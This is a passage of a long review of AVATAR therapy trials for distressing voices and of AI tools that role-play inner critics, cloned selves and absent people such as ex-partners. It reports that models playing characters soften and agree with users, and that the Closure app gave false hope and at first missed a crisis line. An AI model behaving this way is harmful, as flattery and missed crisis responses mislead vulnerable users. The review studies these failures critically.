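Therapists treat a 70 percent match as good, because insisting on a perfect copy could tire the patient before the therapy starts. From then on, the software converts the therapist's speech into the avatar's voice as she talks and moves the avatar's lips to match.

Owen also has to tell the therapist what the voice says. *Reattribution of Auditory Hallucinations Throughout Avatar Therapy* (2025) describes a nine-session version in virtual reality in which patients spend a week writing down everything their voices say, without censoring it. The therapist uses those notes to recreate what the voice usually says.

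### How the avatar gives way

A session lasts about an hour, but the dialogue takes only about ten minutes. Owen and the therapist first agree on what he wants to try and may rehearse it. She then goes to another room, where she can see him through a webcam and talk to him as herself or as the avatar.

In the first dialogue, the avatar says, "You're a waste of space." Owen looks at the floor. The therapist waits a few seconds and says in her own voice, "You're doing fine. Look at him and tell him you've heard enough." Owen mumbles it. The real voice would probably laugh at him, but he seems close to giving up, so she has the avatar repeat its line more quietly. She encourages him again as herself, and this time he looks at the screen and says, "I've heard enough. You say the same thing every day." She has the avatar hesitate and then make an excuse: "Somebody has to tell you."

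Two sessions later, Owen answers the insult at once. If the avatar backed down immediately, he would get little practice at answering a voice that persists, so the therapist, speaking as the avatar, says something harder to answer, "Your sister only rings because she feels guilty." Owen is silent for a moment. The therapist considers stepping in, but sees that he is thinking rather than freezing, and waits. "She rings because we get on," he says. Near the end of therapy the avatar admits, "I didn't think you had it in you," and Owen tells it that he is going out.

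The therapist adjusts the difficulty by choosing which of the voice's phrases to use, how long the avatar resists and when to speak as herself. *It Felt Good to Be Able to Say That Out Loud* (Rutter-Eley, Craig and colleagues, 2026) notes that therapists give less help as the therapy goes on.

The early dialogues work partly as exposure. *Audio Visual Assisted Therapy Aid for Refractory Auditory Hallucinations (AVATAR) therapy* (2026), a systematic review, describes the conversation as a way to face something frightening, gradually gain control and become less afraid. The later concessions give the patient an experience they may never have had. Stephen, a participant interviewed by Rutter-Eley's team, valued them because his own voice "would never give that response".

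The method's obvious weakness is that the therapist has decided in advance that Owen will win. When the daughter's imagined father softened in the empty chair, by contrast, the change came from her. Owen can learn that he is able to stand up to an insult, but the fact that the avatar backs down is no evidence that the voice will do so at home.

### AVATAR2

In AVATAR2, the largest test of the method, Garety and colleagues randomly assigned 345 people at four sites in England and Scotland to a brief form of the therapy, an extended form or usual care alone. All three groups continued with their usual care, which for 94 percent of participants included antipsychotic medication. Participants had been in contact with mental health services for an average of 13 years.

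The brief form has six sessions on facing the voice, answering it assertively and building self-esteem. The extended form has twelve sessions, which start the same way and then relate the voice to the patient's life. If the voice Owen heard sounded like a boy who had tormented him at school, the later dialogues could address what happened there.

Interviewers rated each participant's voices after 16 weeks, when therapy had ended, and again after 28 weeks, without knowing which treatment the participant had received. The table gives the advantage over usual care as *d*.

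| Outcome | Form | 16 weeks | 28 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Brief | 0.38 (significant) | 0.22 |
| Distress | Extended | 0.58 (significant) | 0.38 |
| Overall severity | Brief | 0.45 (significant) | 0.36 |
| Overall severity | Extended | 0.52 (significant) | 0.42 |
| Frequency | Brief | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Frequency | Extended | 0.30 (significant) | 0.43 (significant) |

Distress was the main outcome, and by 28 weeks neither form had a statistically significant advantage on it. The results are consistent with a benefit that lasted or one that had disappeared. For the extended form, the estimate was a benefit of 1.06 points, with a confidence interval running from a benefit of 2.70 points to a harm of 0.59.

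The distress scale runs from 0 to 20, and participants started at an average of almost 16. At 16 weeks, the extended form's advantage was 1.6 points, about what a patient would gain by improving one step on one or two of the scale's five questions. This is a medium effect size because participants' starting scores were close together, with a standard deviation of only 2.75, which is unsurprising in a trial that admitted only people with distressing voices.

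Neither form significantly changed how malevolent people thought their voice was, but after the extended form they saw it as less all-powerful at 28 weeks. Both forms made people more accepting of their voices at both follow-ups. These questionnaires come closer to measuring reflection than distress scores do, and the pattern resembles the version of the empty-chair dialogue in which the daughter's father never softens. The trial had many secondary outcomes, though, so some of its positive results may be due to chance.

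### Ten questionnaires a day

To find out what happens when people hear the voice at home, Edwards and colleagues had 200 of the participants answer questions on a smartphone. The phone prompted them ten times a day at irregular intervals for six days, before treatment and at each follow-up. They completed about 40 percent of the questionnaires.

At both 16 and 28 weeks, people who had the extended form found the voice less upsetting in the moment than people in usual care did. The brief form made no significant difference. In the interviews, by contrast, the brief form had reduced distress at 16 weeks, and the extended form's benefit was no longer significant at 28 weeks.

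The phone data showed no change in how often the voice was present, while the interviewers had found a lasting reduction in frequency after the extended form. This may be partly because the interview's frequency score also counts how much the voice disrupts people's lives, which can improve even if the voice is present as often as before. The phone sample was also smaller and consisted of volunteers.

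Neither form made people more likely to report that they were standing up to the voice at that moment, which is what they had practised with the avatar. They may not have used the skill outside the clinic. But some patients learn to disengage from the voice instead of fighting it, and that improvement would not increase reports of standing up to it. In both groups, when the voice was silent but on people's minds, they felt less strongly that it was more powerful than they were. Owen might no longer dread the voice on his way to the front door, even if he still says nothing when it speaks.

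### The trials before and after

Craig and colleagues' earlier trial compared AVATAR therapy with supportive counselling, a harder test than usual care because the other group also had someone to talk to. But Rutter-Eley and colleagues still give the therapy's effect on the severity of voices at 12 weeks in that trial as 0.8, well above any effect in the AVATAR2 table. The earlier trial used a few experienced therapists at a single site, whereas 17 of the 19 therapists in AVATAR2 were trained for the study. The smaller effects in AVATAR2 may therefore be closer to what an ordinary clinic could expect.

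In Denmark's Challenge trial, patients wore a virtual reality headset for the dialogue. Smith, Vernal and colleagues (2025), in *Immersive virtual reality-assisted therapy targeting persistent auditory verbal hallucinations*, analysed 270 people whose voices had not responded well enough to medication. Half were offered seven weekly sessions and two booster sessions. The others had usual care plus extra contact intended to match the therapy in frequency and length.

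At 12 weeks, the severity of voices had fallen further in the therapy group (*d* = 0.27). Voices were also less frequent at 12 and 24 weeks. Distress, the perceived power of the voice and assertive responding did not differ significantly between the groups.

The Danish trial and AVATAR2 found similar improvements in points on the same severity scale. The Danish patients improved by 2.26 points more than their comparison group, and the British patients by 2.04 with the brief form and 2.32 with the extended one. The Danish effect size, 0.27, is about half of AVATAR2's, mostly because of how the effect sizes were calculated. AVATAR2 divided its difference by the spread of scores before treatment, which was narrow, and the Danish figure implies a spread almost twice as wide.

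Alevizopoulos, Anastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *Biosensor-Integrated Virtual Reality for Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Psychosis*, reviewed 12 randomised trials of avatar and virtual reality therapies for psychosis and found a pooled reduction in voices of 0.24. They rated four of the trials at high risk of bias.

### When the voice gets worse

Making someone listen to their persecutor could harm them. In AVATAR2, researchers recorded 58 serious adverse events, 14 each in the brief and usual-care groups and 30 in the extended group. Two people in the extended group died, one by suicide. The independent committee overseeing the trial judged both deaths unrelated to the therapy. It rated none of the 58 events as related and six as possibly related. Five of those six were hospital admissions.

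Garety and colleagues suggest that the extended group's total was higher partly because its participants had more contact with therapists, who had more chances to hear about problems. Psychiatric admissions were almost equal, with nine in the extended group and eight in each of the others. This offers some support for their explanation, because staff checked everyone's clinical records for admissions at the end. But the extended group had six referrals to crisis teams, compared with one and two in the other groups, and the trial was too small to rule out a real increase.

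Smith and colleagues counted six serious events in the Danish trial that the therapy might have caused: five admissions for worsening voices and one episode of self-harm. *The Challenge of VR for voices in psychosis*, a critical review on the website National Elf Service, adds that 37 percent of participants got temporarily worse. During the treatment period, 30 percent of the therapy group went into hospital, compared with 22 percent of the others. The groups were so small that this difference could be due to chance, but it's still a good reason to have a clinician close by.

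### Hearing insults from someone you like

Rutter-Eley and colleagues interviewed 19 people from AVATAR2. Sixteen had completed the therapy and three had dropped out. Peer researchers, most of whom had heard distressing voices themselves, led the interviews between 11 and 96 weeks after the participants' last session.

All 19 described a strong relationship with their therapist, and many said it had kept them going through the frightening early sessions. Paula said, "I had to trust her to trust the process." She also valued being able to stop or continue as she chose.

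The therapist's double role complicated that trust. Charlotte knew that her therapist was speaking when the avatar abused her, and said that "it hurt a bit" because she liked her therapist. Only two people described such difficult feelings, and four said that the good relationship helped them keep the therapist and the avatar apart. It may also help that the therapist comes back into the room as herself afterwards to talk over what happened, much as an auxiliary in psychodrama de-roles before the sharing.

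Stephen saw the double role as an advantage. He felt that a therapist who had spoken the voice's words to his face understood them in a way that someone who had only heard about them could not.

Some participants did more in the dialogues than stand up to their voices. Joshua, who heard the voice of God, worked out a story with his therapist in which God was angry because he didn't understand what it is like to be human. Joshua spent the sessions explaining this to God. Eight participants said they had come to understand their voices better, partly through talking with the therapist. This is reflection as this report uses the word. Most of them described it months later, but nobody had asked them the same questions before treatment.

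Three people who finished the therapy liked their therapists and could stand up to the avatar, but noticed no real benefit or improvement in their voices. One of them, Mai Su, said the avatar "got a bit soft" and was no longer realistic. At home, when the voice was loud, she forgot the sessions and screamed back at it. Zahid's avatar also gave way, with no noticeable effect on his voices. For these patients, the avatar's concessions seem to have broken the link between it and the voice it represented.

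The three who dropped out had different problems. Grace found the avatar realistic, but after five dialogues she was going home and crying at night. Alexander and James left before their first dialogue because the face on the screen meant nothing to them, and James also felt his mental health team had pushed him into taking part. More realism might have kept James and Alexander, but it would have made things harder for Grace. The trial had 69 dropouts, so these three can't represent the rest.

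### Is the benefit large enough?

When AVATAR2 came out, Science Media Centre Spain collected reactions from three psychiatrists in *Clinical trial tests digital avatar to treat voices in people with psychosis*. Celso Arango considered the trial very well conducted but noted that it had not compared the therapy with an effective psychotherapy such as cognitive behavioural therapy. Alberto Ortiz Lobo called the results unpromising because the improvement in distress was lost by 28 weeks. He also asked how giving a voice a face and a personality might affect people in the long run.

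José García-Valdecasas expected no clinical relevance and thought that groups in which voice-hearers support one another looked more promising. He added that some of the authors had conflicts of interest with companies in the field, which might affect their judgment. Avatar Therapy Ltd does have a stake in the method. King's College London's *The power of digital avatars in psychosis therapy* credits the company with updating the software while the university's researchers refined the therapy.

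Garety and colleagues had anticipated several of these objections. They had decided beforehand that half a standard deviation would count as clinically significant, and the extended form passed that mark at 16 weeks. They point out that much longer courses of CBT for psychosis typically achieve 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. They chose usual care as the comparison because the National Health Service (NHS) doesn't routinely offer the counselling used in the earlier trial, where it had done worse than AVATAR therapy.

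These replies are only partly convincing. On the distress scale, half a standard deviation is less than one and a half points out of 20. The Danish trial shows that an effect size can depend heavily on which standard deviation is used, so comparing *d* with CBT trials is unreliable. A direct comparison is better, and Beaudoin, Potvin and colleagues (2026) designed one for *Virtual Reality–Assisted Therapy Compared to Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, with nine sessions of each treatment.

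According to the National Elf Service review, the Danish researchers had themselves suggested 3 to 5 points as a meaningful difference in severity. Neither their result nor that of either form of therapy in AVATAR2 reached it. The reviewer, who discloses working on a trial of another dialogue therapy for voices, asks how much more money this line of research should get.

Garety and colleagues link the fading benefit to the 42 percent of people who did not complete the extended form, compared with 18 percent for the brief form. But when they estimated the effect on people who would take a full course, they still found no difference at 28 weeks, so dropout is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They also suggest that patients need more practice between sessions. Patients had recordings of their dialogues to play at home, but not everyone used them.

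The interviewers did not know who had received the therapy, and the researchers had registered their analysis plan. These precautions make it hard for a commercial conflict of interest to affect the scores, but they do less to stop researchers from describing a modest result too favorably.

### Replacing the therapist's half of the dialogue

Software already disguises the therapist's voice and moves the avatar's lips, but the therapist still decides what the avatar says and when it backs down. The research funder Wellcome says in *AVATAR* that it is supporting a version that uses AI to provide automated dialogues in English.

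Garety and colleagues wrote in October 2024 that work on this version would begin soon, and in March 2025 *Using Virtual Reality Social Environments to Promote Outcomes' Generalization of AVATAR Therapy* still described it as about to start. Wellcome reports no results from it. The recommendation to use AVATAR therapy in the NHS while researchers gather more evidence is based on the version in which a therapist speaks as the voice.

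Wellcome hopes that automation will reduce the training people need to deliver the therapy. That implies somebody would still run the session, but Wellcome doesn't say who would supervise the AI or take over if a patient became distressed. Garety and colleagues also want to combine AI with mobile technology for practice between sessions, when a therapist might not be listening.

An AI avatar would spare patients like Charlotte the pain of hearing abuse from someone they like, though patients like Stephen would lose a therapist who had spoken the voice's words. It would be harder to make the avatar give way at the right time. Chatbots already play a critical inner voice for people without psychosis, but Owen hears his critic as someone else, and that voice may answer back after the session. If a model drifted toward the milder behaviour that Zhang and colleagues found in *ANIMASK*, it would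 give way before he had done anything to earn it, and he might dismiss it, as Mai Su did. If it kept up the abuse because it had been instructed to stay in character, he would face abuse from the avatar as well as the voice.

The therapists in AVATAR2 averaged more than 11 years' experience of psychological treatment and could see the patient's face while deciding what the avatar should say next. A cautious first trial of a language model could have it propose each line while a therapist watches the patient by webcam, and record how often the therapist changes the line.

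## AI as a part of the self: DIVI, MIND and self-clone chatbots

People without psychosis can also live with a hostile inner voice, though they usually recognise it as their own thinking. Therapists often ask these clients to give the voice a name and a character, so they can look at it from outside and talk back to it. In two-chair dialogue, the client also has to speak for the voice, but a language model can now play that part.

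### A critic named Amos

Haber, Hadar Shoval and colleagues (2025), in *The externalization of internal experiences in psychotherapy through generative artificial intelligence*, describe DIVI, a customised version of ChatGPT that a therapist and client use together. DIVI speaks for the client's inner voice, and the team also built VIVI, which draws it. The clinicians on the team first tried the tools on themselves and concluded that a mental health professional would have to be present.

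A DIVI session has four stages. It opens with warnings that the tool may reflect cultural biases, that the data are not secure and may be used to train models, and that the voice the client is about to hear is not real. The client should also leave out identifying details. In the second stage, the model asks the client what the voice says, what tone it uses, and what name and age would suit it. The model then plays the voice, and the client and therapist can question it or argue with it. In the last stage, the model drops the role and comments on the conversation using a theoretical approach that the therapist chooses, such as cognitive behavioural therapy.

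During the role-play, the client and therapist can use parentheses to address the model rather than the character. The client can say that the portrayal is wrong without the critic answering back, and the therapist can bring in another character. A psychodrama director does much the same when she stops a scene to correct an auxiliary.

Haber and colleagues tried the tools with one volunteer, whom they call Meir, a 32-year-old educator in Tel Aviv. He had two simulated therapy sessions over Zoom with a psychologist, who typed for both of them. Meir's inner voice told him he was worse than his colleagues, and that if he were one of his own students, he wouldn't come to class. He pictured the voice as a cynical, highly educated old man who smoked and had known him since childhood, and named him Amos.

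The psychologist suggested adding a voice to oppose Amos, so Meir described Mira, a loving older woman with long experience supervising educators. In VIVI's first picture, Mira looked too young and felt distant from what he had imagined, and he did not accept one until the third version. Haber and colleagues call such mismatches "empathic failures".

In the dialogue with DIVI, Amos began by calling Meir an imposter. Meir asked him to be more constructive, and within a few exchanges Amos said he wanted Meir to be the best he could be. Meir objected in parentheses that the real Amos saw no potential in him. The model promised to correct the portrayal, and Amos then said Meir lacked the abilities his profession required. Meir answered that this felt like the truth and that he felt exposed.

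Amos had become milder, as models playing characters did in *ANIMASK*. Meir could correct this only by spelling out the contempt that Amos would then show him. A more accurate Amos was also more hurtful, and Meir soon said that the conversation was making him sad.

The psychologist asked Meir where he knew Amos from. Meir realised that Amos came from his father, and that he had never understood whether his father meant to build him up or destroy him. When Meir told Amos this, the model replied, in character, that it didn't matter where the voice came from. A client working alone might have dropped the subject there.

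The psychologist then used parentheses to bring in Mira. She explained that Amos was trying to protect Meir in his own way. When Meir said that this felt destructive, she repeated her kind explanation, and he complained that she was denying Amos's harmful side.

The turning point came when the psychologist told Amos that his insistence on truth might be a way of avoiding emotion. Amos agreed that this might be partly true and called it a defence. Meir then said he had noticed for the first time that the attacks might be a defence that had grown out of his confusing relationship with his father. He felt empathy for Amos and "a pain that we both share".

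Meir put a new understanding of himself into words, so this was reflection as well as relief, though nobody checked whether the understanding lasted. It is less clear whose insight it was. The psychologist proposed the interpretation, the model playing Amos accepted it, and Meir responded as if Amos had revealed something. Models tend to agree with their users, so Amos might have confessed to envy as readily if the psychologist had suggested it. In a two-chair dialogue, Meir himself would have had to answer as Amos, and he could have found that the interpretation was wrong.

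Haber and colleagues worry that patients may come to trust a model's interpretation more than their therapist's. In Meir's session the two interpretations agreed, which raises another problem because the patient heard the therapist's own idea again, apparently backed by the patient's inner voice.

Meir found the experience emotional and profound, but sometimes too exposing, and said he wouldn't want to use the tool without his therapist. He also felt that Amos had manipulated Mira into being more loyal to Amos than to him. The same model wrote both characters, so Mira never had an independent opinion of Amos. Haber and colleagues advise therapists to pause the model when it misrepresents a voice, talk with the patient about the mismatch, and return to ordinary conversation if corrections don't help.

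The case shows that a therapist and a client can use DIVI together, but it provides no evidence that DIVI works as a treatment. Meir was one volunteer in simulated therapy, and nobody measured his symptoms or self-criticism. The psychologist who ran the sessions also wrote the first version of the prompt and the summary of the sessions. The team built the tools in December 2023 and January 2024. A newer model might keep up Amos's tone without a reminder, which would make Amos more convincing but wouldn't show that talking to him helps.

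### Comforting the devil

Meir mostly defended himself against his critic. In *MIND*, the user takes the helper's role and comforts a simulated version of themselves.

The system uses four agents, each a language model with its own instructions. The user types in a worry and chooses a theme, such as work or family, and an agent called the trigger turns these into a scene. The devil speaks as the user's other self in that scene and voices distorted thoughts, for example that one failure means permanent failure. The guide points out the distortions and suggests how to respond. The user then writes something comforting, and the strategist decides whether this has changed the devil's mind and what happens next. The trigger writes the next scene, and the cycle repeats.

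In a published example, a student sits in a study room at two in the morning with a failed exercise in front of her. The devil, speaking as the student, says that she is useless and was never cut out for studying. The comforter reminds her of exams that went well. In her next reply she admits that linear algebra went all right. By the fourth round she says thank you and feels much better.

The devil is told to reject comfort more often than accept it, and the strategist is told that change should be slow. In the example the devil yields after a single message, so written instructions may not be enough to keep a simulated self stubborn. *MIND* presents the example as evidence that the player becomes more self-compassionate. But a model appears to have written the comforter's lines too, in which case there was no human player to become more self-compassionate.

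The devil's role also differs from that of the critic in two-chair dialogue. The critic says "You're useless" and the other chair has to answer, whereas the devil says "I'm useless", which makes it both attacker and target and the user a sympathetic bystander. This may be easier for someone who freezes when criticised, but the user never experiences attacking, or replying while hurt.

*MIND* adapts a virtual reality exercise in which a self-critical person comforts a crying child, then moves into the child's body and hears their own comforting words. *MIND* leaves out this role reversal, so the user never receives the comfort they give.

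The researchers kept the role reversal in one of three comparison conditions, a text version of the exercise. A language model described a crying child's behaviour, and once the child stopped crying, the participant took the child's place and went back over the comforting words. The other two conditions were traditional counselling and a chatbot that acted as a psychologist.

Seven mental health practitioners rated each method from 1 to 5 for immersion, coherence, engagement, emotional relief, satisfaction and interest. *MIND* equalled or beat the others on all six and scored 5 for both satisfaction and interest. Its engagement score was 17 percent higher than that of counselling, which came second.

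Those scores are the opinions of a psychiatrist, two psychotherapists, two rehabilitation therapists and two nurses about the experience. The researchers excluded anyone who was mentally ill. For "emotional relief", participants rated whether the interaction reduced stress, but the researchers did not measure anyone's distress before and after. With seven raters, a one-point change in one person's answer moves the average by 0.14.

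The ratings also varied by theme. When practitioners scored separate examples for seven themes, none got more than 4.5 for satisfaction or interest. Family problems scored lowest for emotional relief, at 3.71, which is discouraging for someone like the daughter. All the testing was in Chinese, and *MIND* calls for clinical trials with patients and supervision by licensed professionals.

The raters preferred *MIND* to the version with the swap, but this doesn't show that the swap is useless. *MIND* also had changing scenes, a guide and a developing story, any of which could have made it more interesting. A fairer test would add the swap to *MIND* for half the users. After comforting the devil, they would take the devil's place and read their own words back.

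### A chatbot that writes like its user

Solomon's paradox is people's tendency to give others wiser advice than they give themselves. *MIND* gets around this by presenting the user's own worry as someone else's. A self-clone chatbot instead collects the user's advice first and gives it back later.

In *Talking to an AI Mirror* (Shirvani, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 180 people spent eight minutes messaging a chatbot that played a friend who felt like a fraud. For 120 of them, the system then built a clone that copied how they wrote. Half of these clones also copied the kinds of support the person had offered the friend, such as advice, compliments or sympathy. These participants talked for ten minutes about a problem of their own with their clone, which posed as their future self who had already got through it. The other 60 people talked to Sam, a chatbot counsellor that followed the same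 approach but didn't imitate them.

If the daughter had told the friend to stop apologising for everything, her clone might tell her the same when she brought up her father. One participant found their clone's suggestions so familiar that they joked that they themselves gave the best advice.

The main outcome was engagement, meaning how interested and connected people felt and how well they thought the chatbot suited their goals. The clone groups together averaged 22.4 and Sam's group 23.4, and the conditions did not differ significantly. Shirvani and colleagues then looked only at the 64 people who had found their clone at least moderately believable. These people averaged about 25, significantly more than Sam's group. The other 56 people in the clone groups must therefore have averaged about 19.

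This comparison favours the clones, because it leaves out the people who found their clone unconvincing but keeps those who found Sam unconvincing. People who enjoy a conversation may also rate the clone as more believable afterwards. The study supports the modest conclusion that some people like talking to a clone and others are put off by it.

The study did not measure wellbeing as an outcome. Even among the believers, motivation for therapy and willingness to use the technology were not significantly higher than in Sam's group. About ten weeks later, 66 of the 120 clone users came back for another conversation and were roughly as engaged as before, so for them the novelty had not worn off. The follow-up didn't measure whether the first conversation had changed how they saw themselves or their problem.

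The comments suggest why some people did not believe in their clone. Some could not imagine becoming so kind or wise. "I find it difficult to believe that I could be that person," one wrote. A clone that speaks kindly may therefore be least convincing to the people who are hardest on themselves. Others stopped believing in the clone when it knew nothing about events in their lives, and then wrote shorter replies and avoided deeper subjects.

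### What could go wrong with a clone

A more faithful copy might be more believable but could do more harm. In *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being*, Shirvani, Crowley and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 mental health professionals and six prospective users about how to design self-clones for people with mild difficulties. None of the interviewees had used a self-clone, so their answers are informed predictions.

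Both groups were most afraid that a clone would confirm what its user already believed. One professional pointed out that a perfect clone would copy a client's insecurities, fears and judgments. Another thought that hearing one's own harsh self-talk repeated could send a person into a depressive spiral. A clone that is too positive may never challenge the user or offer an outside view to test a belief against. Amos and the future selves illustrate both risks. Meir recognised Amos only when Amos was cruel, and nearly half of the clone users did not believe in a kind version of themselves.

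The professionals also warned that users might become attached to a clone and withdraw from other people, or that it might bring up a trauma before they were ready. Shirvani and colleagues add that users may mistake a clone's guesses for knowledge of what they really think, because the guesses are phrased in the users' own style. They recommend copying traits selectively, telling users that the clone is a fallible model of them, and involving a professional for more complex problems.

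One professional suggested a use close to full role reversal, in which the user would play a parent or partner and the clone would play the user. The daughter could type as her father and get replies in her own phrases, perhaps noticing a sarcasm she had never been on the receiving end of.

The framework only sketches this idea, and the clones in the 2025 study would have been poorly suited to it because they learned from messages in which people were comforting a friend. To show the daughter how she comes across to her father, a clone would have to learn from messages she had written to him while angry, which a cautious designer would leave out.

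### Who writes the critic's lines

| Method | Who writes the inner voice's lines | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Two-chair dialogue | The client | Speaks for both sides |
| DIVI | A model, from the client's description and corrections | Answers the critic |
| MIND | A model, from a worry the user types in | Comforts the distressed self |
| Self-clone chatbot | A model, imitating the user's messages | Talks over a problem with the clone |

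Having a model supply these lines can make the exercise easier to begin. Many of the patients Josek and colleagues interviewed had struggled to start a chair dialogue. A model always produces a response, and that response may surprise the client.

The model's mistakes can be useful too. When it got Amos wrong, Meir complained that Amos saw no potential in him, which was one of his clearest statements about what his critic believed. The daughter's correction of her double in the psychodrama session was useful in the same way. This only works if the client feels free to object. Someone who already believes the critic may accept a harsh line the model made up and add it to their self-criticism.

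The greater loss is that the critic's softening is no longer strong evidence of change in the client. Greenberg and Webster could treat softening as a sign of resolution because their clients voiced the critic themselves, but in DIVI and *MIND* a model produces it. *MIND*'s strategist even ends the story once it judges that the devil's thinking is no longer distorted, so a session can finish successfully without any change in the user. Anyone studying the transcripts would have to look for change in the user's own lines.

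In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) studied how people experience having a model write their inner speech. In the summer of 2024, they asked 28 people, almost all graduate students, to write about something stressful. GPT-4o then rewrote each account in the first person with a more constructive outlook, so that "I failed" might become "I am learning".

Afterwards, participants' negative feelings had fallen by an average of 0.61 on a five-point scale. But their sense that the text was true to their current self fell by 1.29, and their sense of owning it fell by 1.93. They rated the new text 0.61 closer to the person they wanted to be. The study had no comparison group and took its measurements immediately, so the relief might have followed any pause after writing. The drop in ownership is unsurprising, since a model had rewritten the text. Participants could edit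 the new version only after rating it, so the scores don't show whether editing would have made it feel more like their own.

Their explanations are more informative than the scores. Some experienced the text as a mirror, and one said that reading it aloud sounded like personally affirming the thoughts. Others saw it as another self or as an outsider giving advice. One participant asked, "Why are you trying to be me?" Another felt that the model was putting words in their mouth, but was open to suggestions from a voice that didn't pretend to be them. A third objected that the rewriting had smoothed over the jagged parts of the story that she wanted to keep.

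These reactions give some support to DIVI's separation of the voice from the client. Amos has his own name, calls Meir "you" and is introduced with a warning that he isn't real, so Meir can reject what Amos says without rejecting a statement that begins with "I". A self-clone has less of this separation so that it can sound familiar. However, Yang and colleagues did not compare the two arrangements, and their participants reacted to a rewritten text, not a conversation.

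A therapist could also use the model but leave the decisive lines to the client. The model might play Amos until Meir knew how the argument usually went. When the psychologist suggested that Amos was avoiding emotion, Meir would take over the part and answer. If he still expressed only contempt, the psychologist would know that the critic had not softened.

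## AI as the absent person: rehearsal partners, former partners and the dead

Only Meir could say whether the model had got Amos right, because Amos existed only in Meir's mind. The daughter's father is a real man who could object to the words a model wrote for him if he ever saw them. She might want a model to play him so that she can practise before she rings him, or hear the apology he never gave. If he had died, she might want to keep talking to him.

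These conversations could look alike on a screen, but a wrong reply does different harm in each. When the daughter is practising, it hardly matters whether her father would say a particular line, as long as it is the kind of thing she will have to answer. If she wants an apology, a wrong reply gives her a false account of why he turned on the radio. After his death, she might mistake an invented reply for a memory of him.

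### Practising a difficult conversation

*Rehearsal* (Shaikh, Chai and colleagues, 2023) describes an early practice system based on a theory that sorts what people say in a dispute into appeals to interests, rights and power. The daughter appeals to power if she says, "You'll never see me again," and to rights if she says, "A father is supposed to take his child's side." She appeals to interests if she says, "I'd like us to be able to talk, and I think you would too." According to the theory, threats tend to provoke more threats, while talking about what each side needs makes agreement more likely.

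The researchers found that GPT-4 made a poor opponent when they simply told it to play one. It offered solutions even when the user had offered none, so almost any approach seemed to work. They then had the model keep a score of how close the dispute was to being resolved, but with this change it rarely gave way, however well the user behaved. In the finished system, the model first chooses the character's next strategy, then updates the score, then writes the reply. The character agrees only after the user has appealed to interests several times. Users can also see and try out other messages they could have sent.

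Forty people watched a four-minute lecture on the theory and read a list of its strategies. Half of them also practised with the system on up to three scenarios. Everyone then had a ten-turn argument by text with a researcher who didn't know who had practised. On average, those who had practised appealed to interests 3.0 times, compared with 1.5 for the others, and used threats and other power strategies 1.0 times, compared with 2.9. They also scored higher on a quiz about the strategies, but the difference was not significant.

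The test came straight after the training, so it can't show whether the skill lasts. The researcher also followed the same theory as the training, retaliating against threats and yielding to repeated cooperation, but the daughter's father might do neither. Practice didn't change everyone. One participant who had used the system said that once the other person was rude, they "did not want them to get their way".

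People who used *Rehearsal* got both practice and feedback, so the study doesn't show which of the two helped. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* separates them in a much larger experiment called Lend an Ear. In it, 968 US adults each had three four-minute text conversations with characters in trouble, such as someone who had lost a job or a parent. One group only practised. Between conversations, the other groups watched two videos of less than a minute each, got personal feedback from a model acting as a coach, or did both.

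A model then scored the participants' messages. Participants gained points for asking to hear more, acknowledging feelings and showing understanding, and lost points for giving unwanted advice, turning the conversation to themselves and dismissing feelings. In the table, a reliable improvement is one too large for measurement error to explain.

| Between conversations | Participants who reliably improved | Average gain beyond practice alone, in standard deviations |
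|---|---|---|
| Nothing (practice only) | 2.9% | – |
| Two short videos | 9.0% | 0.55 |
| Feedback from the AI coach | 21.6% | 0.98 |
| Videos and feedback | 26.3% | 1.26 |

Practice alone did almost nothing, so an app that only played the daughter's father might teach her very little about talking to him. Even with coaching, most people didn't improve reliably, though they had only three short conversations to learn from.

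Participants were poor judges of their own performance. After their conversations, 87 percent said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but only 9 percent had done so according to the model's scores. The model's standard may have been too strict, but people's self-ratings were also almost unrelated to their scores. This is another reason for caution about studies in which people rate their own insight.

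The same model, GPT-4o, played the characters, coached the participants and scored them, so the participants might have learned only how to raise GPT-4o's scores. To check this, the researchers asked 150 other people to choose the more empathic of two conversations. They chose the higher-scoring one 73 percent of the time when the scores differed by five points, but only 51 percent of the time when they differed by one. The average gain from coaching was about three points, so a listener would probably notice the improvement some of the time.

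The experiment took about 20 minutes, and participants weren't tested again later. The characters were strangers, and the researchers caution that families and close friends may need a different kind of support. Neither system used role reversal, since users always spoke as themselves.

### An apology from an app

In May 2025, a journalist tested Closure, an app for people who have been ghosted. According to 404 Media's *This Chatbot Promises to Help You Get Over That Ex*, the user chooses a type of person, such as a date, friend, relative or recruiter, and answers a few questions about how they met and how things ended. The app, which used GPT-4o, then writes to the user as that person.

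The journalist described a man who had stopped texting after a first date. The simulated man apologised and said he had liked the journalist but panicked, and had thought about the date a lot since. When the journalist suggested going out again, he said he would love to but was still scared, and added, "You're amazing". The app had no information about why the real man had lost interest, but its replies gave someone who was trying to stop thinking about him a new reason to hope.

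The journalist also described two violent former partners to the app. One simulated partner opened by saying how much he missed the journalist and asked to explain himself. When the journalist typed "I am suicidal" to the other, he replied with sympathy but no crisis line, which appeared only after the words "I want to kill myself". The app's founder, Anna Iokhimovich, called the missing crisis line a bug and fixed it, but said the characters were designed to be "apologetic, empathetic and not confronting in any way" to avoid causing more distress.

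Some users were grateful. One reviewer felt "surprisingly content" after a simulated ex explained himself, and planned to use the app to talk to their parents, who had also cut off contact. The relief may well have been real, but nobody measured how long it lasted or whether the reviewer understood the ex any better. The journalist's test covered only a few conversations with an early version of the app, so it shows what Closure could do to a user but not how often it did.

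### Imagined replies and invented ones

Suppose the daughter uses Closure. She types in her father's age and writes that he turned on the radio when she told him about her divorce. The app answers as him: "I was scared you'd end up alone, and I didn't know what to say." In the psychodrama session, she said almost the same thing when she played her father and the director interviewed her.

When she sat in his chair, she had to imagine his answer from what she knew about him, and the director could ask follow-up questions or wait until she found something. If contempt had been the only reason she could think of, they would both have learned how she saw him. With the app, a model generates the answer from a few details and what apologetic fathers generally say, and she only has to read it. She can reject it, as Meir rejected the mild version of Amos, but she opened the app because she wanted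 an apology, so she has less reason to question one.

Neither answer is evidence of what her father felt. But she knows that the answer she imagined came from her, whereas the software's answer may feel like new information because it contains things she didn't write. It is only a guess based on two sentences about him.

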